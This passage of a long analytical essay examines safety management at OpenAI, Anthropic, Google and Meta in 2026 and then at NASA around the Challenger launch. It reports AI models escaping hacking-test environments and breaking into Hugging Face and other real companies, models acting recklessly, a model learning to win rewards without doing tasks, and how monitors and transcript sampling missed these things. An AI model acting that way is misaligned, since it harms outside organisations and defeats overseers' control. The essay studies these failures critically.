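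If the New Yorker's figure is right, OpenAI took credit for a very large safety budget and used most of the promised chips for something else. Altman may have come to think less of the research. He told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", and that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". An executive is entitled to drop research he doesn't believe in, but OpenAI could have announced that it was withdrawing its public pledge.

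### Teams that came and went

In June 2024 a group of current and former employees published an open letter asking AI companies for more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped organise the letter, said several people still at OpenAI had endorsed it anonymously because they feared retaliation. In a New York Times story carried by NZ Herald, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held responded that the company was proud of its track record.

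That August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. His worries began earlier, but he said there was no turning back after November 2023, when the board fired Altman, OpenAI quickly rehired him, and three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats.

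Miles Brundage, who ran OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024 after having difficulty publishing research. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its economic research under the chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but Brundage did not specify where the rest of the staff would go, according to Fortune (2024). In June 2025 two watchdog groups published "The OpenAI Files", a long collection of complaints about the company's leadership and safety culture. It drew on legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts (Fortune, 2025), so it is useful for finding the complaints but adds limited independent confirmation. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which CTech described as another predecessor of Preparedness, the team that then remained.

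OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI shut the team down at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this to TNW and said that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both sides agree that senior people inside existing teams now handle the separate risks, but they disagree about whether that still amounts to a Preparedness team.

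A good argument for the new arrangement is that a specialist who sits with the engineers can get something changed, whereas a central risk team can end up accumulating warnings written by people who are not close to the models. Many security departments have moved in this direction for that reason, as TNW pointed out. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about measurable and unmeasurable work is a reason to keep the jobs separate, because a person who assesses biological risk inside a team with a launch date shares that team's reasons to finish on time. Jain's position helps, since it gives specialists on different teams one superior who is responsible for safety. It would help much more if she could hold back a release on her own authority, but OpenAI did not address that in its reply to TNW.

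The departures are harder to interpret than the closures. Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor, left in July as OpenAI moved safety back into its research organisation, and the ethics lead and the chief futurist have also left. But Business Insider counted twelve executives who left OpenAI in the first eight months of 2026, including people who ran finance, sales and applications. With that much turnover, a few safety departures are not strong evidence that OpenAI holds safety in particular contempt. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness for about five months, stayed to study the implications of self-improving AI.

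### Two employees and a release date

The most direct evidence about management comes from The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, published on 29 September 2026. The article reported that two unnamed employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and that the executives had replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed. Months after their warning, models under test attacked Hugging Face and other outside organisations.

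The reporters saw the emails, which makes this account much stronger than one person's memory of a meeting. It is nearly a textbook case of production pressure, since the executives answered a question about monitoring with a delivery date. But the emails remain unpublished, so outsiders can't check which tests the two employees meant, what they asked for, or whether the executives gave other reasons.

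Other employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, make most of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Altman is not deeply involved. This detail appears in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the full article, and also rests on anonymous sources. A chief executive can reasonably delegate security. But if the employees are right, OpenAI did not leave it entirely to specialists without power, because a company's president can normally delay a test or a launch. The answer to the two employees would then be a choice about priorities by people with the authority to choose differently, though nobody has reported whether Brockman or Stuckey wrote it.

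Two employees also said that colleagues had spent months raising concerns about model testing and about flaws in the software OpenAI uses for its own security. They said management dismissed these concerns or acted on them very slowly.

Independent researchers who found flaws in OpenAI's systems had similar experiences. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI about a weakness that would have let an attacker read all OpenAI employees' Slack conversations. OpenAI at first objected to the way Hacktron tested it, and Stuckey wrote in a shared channel that it was a pity the researchers had gone so far to demonstrate the problem. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500. In September Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy non-profit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats. He heard nothing for a long time through the official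 programme, but engineers took up the problem once he contacted Stuckey and another person he knew at the company.

Big software companies receive many worthless bug reports, so a slow reply alone is not damning. Wardle's case is more worrying because he got through using personal contacts after the official channel had failed. A researcher without contacts at OpenAI might have given up.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and acts immediately on flaws that outside researchers submit. He also acknowledged the company had to improve its security work faster, and said it had slowed some of its AI research.

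### What OpenAI found when it investigated itself

A month before the newspaper's story, OpenAI had published its own explanation of the July attacks, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which acknowledges that an internal team saw agents breaking their restrictions as early as late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the accompanying technical report, reported that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July after an outage, then repaired the affected system and resumed testing. The leaders in charge of that response did not know about some of the most important behaviour and did not understand its significance.

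This is an example of structural secrecy, in which the division of labour and reporting lines keep safety information from people who could act on it, without anyone hiding it. Similarly, GM had the Wisconsin trooper's report in its files while its engineers were trying to understand the airbag failures. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its shorter public post of the same date it wrote "should have", which accepts slightly more blame.

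OpenAI also had software that would probably have helped. It read the reasoning that many of the company's models write out as they work, and flagged signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI used it on many of its most advanced training runs and on most of its employees' coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the attacks. The company concluded that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat generous, because OpenAI had improved that version using what it learned from the incident.

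The testers had a good reason to use fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have, since they wanted to find out how much the models could do. That reason doesn't justify leaving out the monitoring, because software that only reads and reports doesn't stop a model from showing what it can do. The two employees had complained about monitoring during tests, and OpenAI's own investigation shows that they had identified a real gap.

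Afterwards, OpenAI said that it was writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. When the monitoring software raises one of the most severe alerts, the people on duty now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June the staff on call had let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule comes close to stop authority, though the real test will be a severe alert just before a launch.

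Besides extending its monitoring, OpenAI moved staff to security and safety work during the two-week training pause in the summer. In August Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to an anonymous source in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Two sources said that he had recently taken charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems. Sottiaux evidently had the authority to move that many engineers, which specialist staff lack. But he also has products to deliver, so much depends on which job he puts first when the two conflict.

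In September OpenAI disclosed that the new protections had failed to keep its latest models off the internet, and that a review had found earlier episodes that nobody had noticed at the time. The company paused training of its most powerful models. On 28 September it postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the newest version of its leading model, because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to 杨.

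In September OpenAI's leadership delayed a release because its researchers were worried, which it had refused to do for the two employees earlier in the year. But by then the attacks were public and state attorneys general were looking into them, so another incident would have done the company far more harm. The decision shows that OpenAI can act on a warning from its staff, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do without outside scrutiny.

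### Neglect, surprise or both

OpenAI's general answer to its critics, as spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters, is that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world, that it invests heavily in security, and that recent events show its security programme working. The last claim has some support. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and federal agents arrested one of its engineers, whom prosecutors charged with planting it. But prosecutors also allege that the engineer used an AI tool meant for employees to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, which is the kind of wide access to internal information that the earlier warnings had been about.

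Another defence is that the models improved faster than anybody expected. In *The Defender's Window*, a post on his own site, Brockman admitted that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". An OpenAI employee who works on agent security made a related argument in a September 2026 essay, blaming both sudden gains in capability and a gap between security researchers and safety researchers.

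Surprise explains much of what happened. A test environment strong enough for last year's models may be too weak for this year's, and the staff on call in June had little experience of agents that behaved this way. Surprise explains the lack of monitoring less well, because two employees had already warned about it and OpenAI thought the monitoring software worth running elsewhere.

The gap between the two professions is also a plausible explanation, because each can assume the other will handle a model that breaks into servers. The events between May and July fit this explanation, although OpenAI has not said which kind of team made the May observations. Management would still be responsible, because it decides whether the two departments share warnings, and neither department can easily force the other to listen.

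Many security professionals were unimpressed by talk of a new kind of threat. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasised missed warnings and significant gaps in monitoring and governance. Many AI safety researchers saw the attacks mainly as evidence that developers can't yet give their models the right aims. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) partly agreed with both groups in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They have argued for years against treating AI as uniquely uncontrollable, and they thought OpenAI's precautions were inadequate. They also thought known methods of control (ways to restrict and monitor what an agent does) would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

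They said more capable agents will still need better controls than anyone has now, so they called for research into new methods, work to turn existing research into usable tools, and organisational changes to ensure companies adopt them. They also wanted the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They conceded that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions voluntarily.

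Neglect and an unsolved problem together explain the events better than either does alone. OpenAI was neglectful in July, when it left a tool it already owned unused after employees had told it that monitoring was inadequate. In September the company was paying close attention, had moved staff onto the problem and had added new protections, but its models still got past them, which carelessness can't easily explain. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed attacks by their own models, which suggests that OpenAI's management was not the only cause. Kokotajlo, who has criticised OpenAI since he left, told the New York Times that its security was poor and its training sloppy, but that the other companies were not much better.

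Critics inside the company most often cite competition as the explanation. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* reported that Altman has since told TIME that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum". In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to require AI developers to secure the systems they control. Such a law would also bind OpenAI's rivals and so remove some of the competitive disadvantage of being careful, but OpenAI did not need a law to switch on its own monitoring software.

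Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face incident, and other states' attorneys general have asked it to preserve internal documents. If one of these investigations makes the two employees' emails public, outsiders will be able to see what the employees asked for and who turned them down.

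## Anthropic, Google and Meta: how far the pattern extends beyond one company

In the 2026 attacks by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, each model got into outside organisations' systems during a security test. The three companies had different managers from OpenAI's, but all had hired the same contractor to run the tests. OpenAI also used this contractor and reported the same kind of fault, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. The trouble in these tests came more from a basic check that company and contractor each left to the other than from ignored warnings.

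### Who was meant to check the connection

The contractor, Irregular, builds simulated computer networks where AI developers test how well a model can hack. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, without the safeguards that customers get. The tests are safe only if the model can't reach real computers, but in some of Irregular's tests the internet connection was open.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Irregular supplied the test environment, and Anthropic supplied the instructions telling the model that it had no internet access. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and wrote that neither knew the connection was open. Its staff had therefore described another company's machines incorrectly, and a test of the connection would have shown the error.

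The misunderstanding may have been broader than one wrong setting. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that the tests typically did have internet access. Irregular, however, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was not supposed to get online. If the source is right, the two sides had no shared description of the test to check the internet connection against. Irregular has since promised to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers, which suggests that the earlier documentation was inadequate.

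Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published after most of its customers had made their own disclosures, describes jobs that each involve thousands of simulations on at least two models. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to finish one. Its customers choose their release dates, so some of this production pressure probably comes from them. Irregular normally checks that a fictional company in a test doesn't share its name with a real one, but in the scenario it discussed most fully, the check missed a little-known website.

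The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic first reported took place in April, and nobody noticed for months. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own records and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found three incidents. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three victims, and neither had detected anything.

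In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set of tests that its search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic found the first three incidents within a day once it looked, so finding them was not technically difficult. It had monitored some high-risk tests while they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find incidents this rare. The three incidents involved 6 of 141,006 runs, so a reviewer who read a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing at least one of the six.

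Irregular argued that its logs are unusually hard to monitor because a hacking test is full of suspicious activity by design. That is true, but this difficulty is also the reason for hiring a specialist. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, said that this was "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing".

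### How each company explained it

Google's three incidents happened in May. Irregular says it notified all the relevant companies in late July, so Google had probably known for about seven weeks when it confirmed the incidents on 18 September. By then the Wall Street Journal had the story. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), relaying an article in The Verge, Google had not disclosed the incidents because it did not consider them misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. Google called them "mistaken identity" and said the model had stopped each time it realised it had reached a real company.

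The model stopped, which counts in its favour. But Google used a research category to decide whether to tell the public about a failure in its testing. GM's engineers did something similar when they classed a stalling car as a customer satisfaction issue. The open connection was a hazard whatever the model intended, and other companies that used outside testers could have learned from it. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the affected organisations and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing.

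Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* made Meta's case public, relying on unnamed people familiar with it. One of them said the model had also changed the other company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the break-in on 5 August. Its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company Meta uses", according to a CNN report quoted by Willison (2026). According to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*, Irregular told the BBC that this was exactly the same fault Anthropic had already disclosed. The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* reported few other details.

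Meta's explanation is accurate but incomplete. Irregular supplied the faulty environment, but Meta chose the contractor, provided a model capable of breaking into a company, and could have asked for proof that the network was isolated. In a letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called "misconfigurations" with testing partners unacceptable when so much is at stake, and asked for federal testing standards and disclosure requirements.

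Anthropic took more of the responsibility. In July it wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone" and listed checks that either company could have made. It also described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which it said had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. In September, after a longer analysis, it withdrew much of that explanation. It concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It added that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

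In September, Anthropic attributed part of the problem to its own training and testing, after attributing it to a contractor's settings in July. It could have protected its reputation by leaving the July account uncorrected, so the correction is good evidence of candour. It also shows how easily a real fault at a supplier can lead a company to examine itself less closely.

Irregular's report drew harsher criticism. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that it gave three different reasons for the clash of names, which implied a failed process, an unavoidable limitation and an accident of timing. Irregular did not say how many incidents there were or who was responsible for the corrective measures. The Record contrasted this with a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, about unauthorised actions a model took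 during the institute's own tests. The institute counted the incidents, said when it had detected them and promised an independent review.

The institute's case complicates the commercial explanation, because a public agency with no product to sell also lost control of a test. But the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and it said its investigation found no harm.

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow the same practices. By default the tester must keep the model off the internet, and someone must verify this before every test. The tester should also tell the model which systems are off limits, monitor each run live and end any run that breaks the rules. These duties are much clearer than before, but most of them fall on the contractor. Anthropic has promised to check the vendors it relies on more rigorously,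 and how well it does this will determine whether it shares the work or only assigns it in writing.

### Cathedral and the business software

In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under twelve hours. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which lets outsiders look for weaknesses and report them. Four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had founded the company a few months earlier. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the way in was through commercial software that Anthropic buys for administration, sales, personnel and IT.

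Cathedral's draft report said its agents had reached material including meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models. It argued that ordinary weaknesses in business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations, and described this as a wake-up call for American companies.

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of systems, which held some business contacts and basic account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. Cathedral's researchers had earlier tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed, the company told the Washington Post (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims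 It Hacked Anthropic*).

The two sides also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the minimum. Cathedral sells AI security tools to government and business, so it benefits if the result looks alarming, while Anthropic benefits if it looks modest. Both agree on the main fact, that outsiders got into internal systems through software Anthropic had bought.

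Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Washington Post's invitation and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He believed every company has trouble with outside applications that connect to its systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his comments in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

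Stamos's judgement seems fair. Anthropic can't rewrite a supplier's code, so it depends on the supplier to repair a flaw. But it decides which products to buy, what information to put in them and which other systems they may connect to. It can also stop using them, and according to 凤凰网, it disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it.

If Anthropic's account of the failed direct attempts is right, its own software held up well. Both the test incidents and the Cathedral intrusion began in places it shared with another company. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already described the first of these gaps, saying that months of work to strengthen the company's defences had missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all". The same post maintains that the company's internal security did not contribute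 to the test incidents, which is true only if internal security excludes contractors' work.

### What people inside have reported

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and published his farewell letter. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it is to let values govern actions, and that people there faced constant pressure to set aside what matters most. The letter is a signed, first-hand account, but it describes no particular launch or rejected warning. It is therefore evidence of pressure at Anthropic, but little evidence of what its managers did under that pressure.

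Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week and explained why in a New York Times essay. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would give the company a reason to exploit what users confide in the chatbot. Her objection concerns OpenAI's business model and has little bearing on whether security staff can stop a test.

In the summer of 2026, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter calling for companies to coordinate the pace of AI development. At OpenAI, the executives who answered the two employees' request for better monitoring had disagreed with them. The joint letter doesn't rule out such disputes at Anthropic, since people who agree about what the industry should do can still disagree about a particular release.

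### What interviews with AI workers found

Well before 2026, researchers had described how companies passed responsibility on and how little power their specialist staff had. *Owning Ethics*, a 2019 paper by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, draws on interviews and fieldwork with people in Silicon Valley whose job was to handle ethical questions, whom it calls "ethics owners". They were trying to change their companies from within, and had to do it in terms their companies already accepted. The paper identifies three assumptions behind those terms: that talented engineers can be trusted to make good choices, that a problem has a technical solution, and that ethics must fit what the market allows. An ethics owner who wanted to stop a profitable product would therefore have had to argue against all three.

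David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). They asked about the questions that responsible AI guidelines expect engineers to answer, such as how a system might cause harm. The engineers often thought these questions were not their responsibility or were beyond their power to address. Software engineers build in modules so that each person can work on one part without understanding the rest. Many of those interviewed divided responsibility for ethics the same way, assuming it belonged to whoever had made the previous component or would use the next one. Some of the remaining ethics work went to low-status staff.

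Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin, Andrew Smart and Riitta Katila studied the people who receive that work. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), they interviewed 25 technology workers, most of whom were trying to get ethical practices adopted in product development. The workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Their results were hard to quantify, while their colleagues had numerical targets, the difficulty Holmstrom and Milgrom had modelled. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they depended on. With little formal authority, they had to persuade people one at a time, and they took a personal risk whenever they objected to a product.

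These studies are better evidence of how the pattern works than of how common it is. The samples are small, and people who agree to talk about ethics at work may be unusually frustrated or committed. The interviews also took place when few companies had AI agents that could attack a server, and they mostly covered harms such as bias and loss of privacy.

The events of 2026 allow a rough check of these findings. The Irregular incidents closely fit what Widder and Nafus described, with a testing contractor in place of the next engineer in the chain. OpenAI's repeated closure of safety teams resembles the reorganisations that Ali and her colleagues described. Their finding about authority needs more qualification, because specialists at some frontier AI companies now have much more power than ethics staff did in 2023. Anthropic says that in April 2026 its security team directed a company-wide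 effort that took priority over other work, including research, when necessary.

### Cases where leadership held back

Anthropic's August post gives several examples of lost time. In February the company threw away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to win rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze changes to its simulated training tasks for about a month. Staff had been producing these tasks faster than the company could vet them. During the freeze Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for faults and reinstated them only after repairs.

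Around the same time, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Its product teams paused most new features, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work. After the July discoveries, the company also paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks, and part of that training was still paused at the end of August.

The February and April measures are more informative because, unlike OpenAI's pauses later in the year, they came before the company knew of any incident, so public embarrassment can't explain them. Anthropic may still have had commercial reasons, since faulty training tasks also produce worse models. The dates and numbers also come from Anthropic itself, in a post published a month after it admitted to the break-ins. METR's investigation of the incidents could provide a partial check, because the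 agreement lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with the investigators.

Even this effort had the weaknesses seen elsewhere. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the monitoring software's warnings about a training task as false alarms, so faulty tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. No executive overruled the reviewers. They had the information and authority they needed, but made the wrong call while the volume of work was growing faster than the system could handle.

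Companies have also withheld finished models. Anthropic gives selected partners Claude Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, while ordinary customers get models such as Claude Fable 5 with the safeguards. Anthropic gave up more in 2022, when it finished training the first version of Claude in the summer and did not release it. The company said it wanted more safety testing and was reluctant to set off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the lead in the market.

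Google had a chatbot even earlier. Two of its researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, built one around 2020 and pressed the company to let the public use it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives refused because the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The usual complaint is the reverse, that managers want to launch and staff object. Google also had a very profitable search business that a chatbot might damage, so it had less to lose by being cautious than a start-up would have. De Freitas and Shazeer left in 2021 to found their own company. Anthropic and Google both opened chatbots to outside users in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared.

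## NASA's shuttle accidents: a safety office that depended on the launch programme

NASA, the American space agency, has no shareholders, so its accidents help show whether leaders neglect safety only when profits are at stake. It lost two space shuttles, each with a crew of seven. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. In both cases engineers had recognised the danger, and the managers who could have acted were much less worried. NASA set up a new safety office after Challenger, but investigators in 2003 found that shuttle safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for funding.

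### A seal that was not meant to burn

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the pad. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, made them in segments in Utah, and crews stacked the segments in Florida. Each joint between segments had two O-rings, rubber loops that ran around the booster, with putty to keep hot gas away from them. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap and seal it, and the secondary ring was a backup.

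A test in 1977 showed that the joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He also wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed, warning of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. Investigators for the Rogers Commission, led by former secretary of state William Rogers, found no reply to either memo, according to the commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

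Hot gas first burned a primary O-ring in flight in November 1981. A year later Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened, which meant one failed ring could kill the crew. NASA's rules required such systems to survive a single failure, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Much of the paperwork still described the joint as having a backup.

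According to the commission's flight-by-flight list, gas damaged these joints on one of the first nine flights and on six of the next fifteen. Meanwhile, Thiokol and NASA had raised the pressure they used to check the seals for leaks. They knew the higher pressure could blow holes in the putty and let jets of hot gas reach the rings, but they wanted to be sure the check worked.

They justified each new flight by calculating how much damage a ring could take. In 1984 they put the worst possible erosion at 2.3 millimetres and cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 2.4 millimetres missing had still held, a margin of about 5%. Then, in June 1985, Thiokol took apart a similar joint at the nozzle of a recovered booster. The primary ring had lost 4.3 millimetres, though the latest forecast was 1.8 at most, and it had never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a "launch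 constraint", which was supposed to stop flights until NASA had dealt with the problem. He then waived it for each of the next six launches and for Challenger's last. Senior shuttle managers outside Marshall did not know that the constraint existed.

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers that July of "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a task force, and in October one of its members, Robert Ebeling, began a progress report with "HELP!" In December Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-open problem reports. Thiokol proposed closing the one on the seal, although it had not fixed the problem. When Rogers asked the engineer Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had rejected the proposal, but Marshall's staff recorded the problem as closed five days before the launch.

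### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers heard that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. The coldest rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and that flight had left jet-black soot behind a primary ring. Laboratory tests had shown that cold rubber was slow to spring back. At 50°F, a squeezed ring had not regained contact with the metal after ten minutes.

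In a conference call at 5:45 p.m., according to testimony to the Rogers Commission, Thiokol suggested delaying the launch. Judson Lovingood of Marshall thought that Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, ought to know, but Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to tell him.

A larger call began at 8:45 p.m. Boisjoly explained that a cold ring would be hard, more like a brick pushed into a crack than a sponge, and might seal too late. The others asked him to put numbers on his concern, and he said he couldn't. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly replied that far more had got past on the cold flight. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then gave the company's recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F.

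Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and asked whether the company expected him to wait until April. He later said that people had quoted the remark about April out of context. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

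Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted thirty minutes. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went on arguing with photographs and a sketch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision. They relied on the secondary ring and on an earlier test in which a ring with a deep cut had still sealed. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's own representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call and was told it was not his concern.

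Within an hour Mulloy and Reinartz spoke to Aldrich by phone. They discussed rough seas, which might stop ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore, the launch director Gene Thomas and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had never heard of Thiokol's objection. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known about it.

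### Who had to prove what

Before a launch, NASA normally expected a contractor to show that its equipment was ready. Lund told the commission that this time Thiokol had found itself trying to prove the opposite: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Nobody had flown the rings at anything like the forecast temperature, so neither side could prove its case, and the launch went ahead because the burden of proof was on those who opposed it.

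The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported in 1986 that NASA's managers defended themselves by saying the engineers' data "didn't hold together". They had a point about the presentation. The people on the call compared only the flights with damaged rings, and those flights had taken place at both warm and cool temperatures. The pattern appears when you include the undamaged flights. Gas had damaged the joints on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest. NASA and Thiokol had the figures in their own records, but neither had done the analysis.

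In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The engineers' estimate was closer to the record of other rockets. The launch range's safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought that great care might reduce the rate to below 1 in 100. The shuttle eventually flew 135 times and NASA lost two, or 1 in 68. If the managers had been right, two losses in that many flights would have had about a one-in-a-million chance.

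Feynman also objected to how managers used the term "safety factor". They had argued that the rings had a safety factor of three because gas had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed. He compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The beam was not supposed to crack at all, so the bridge has no safety factor.

He found much better practice in the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested every change as a suspicious customer would, and treated each error it found as serious. Managers had recently suggested cutting these tests because they were expensive and the software had a good record.

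### The missing safety staff

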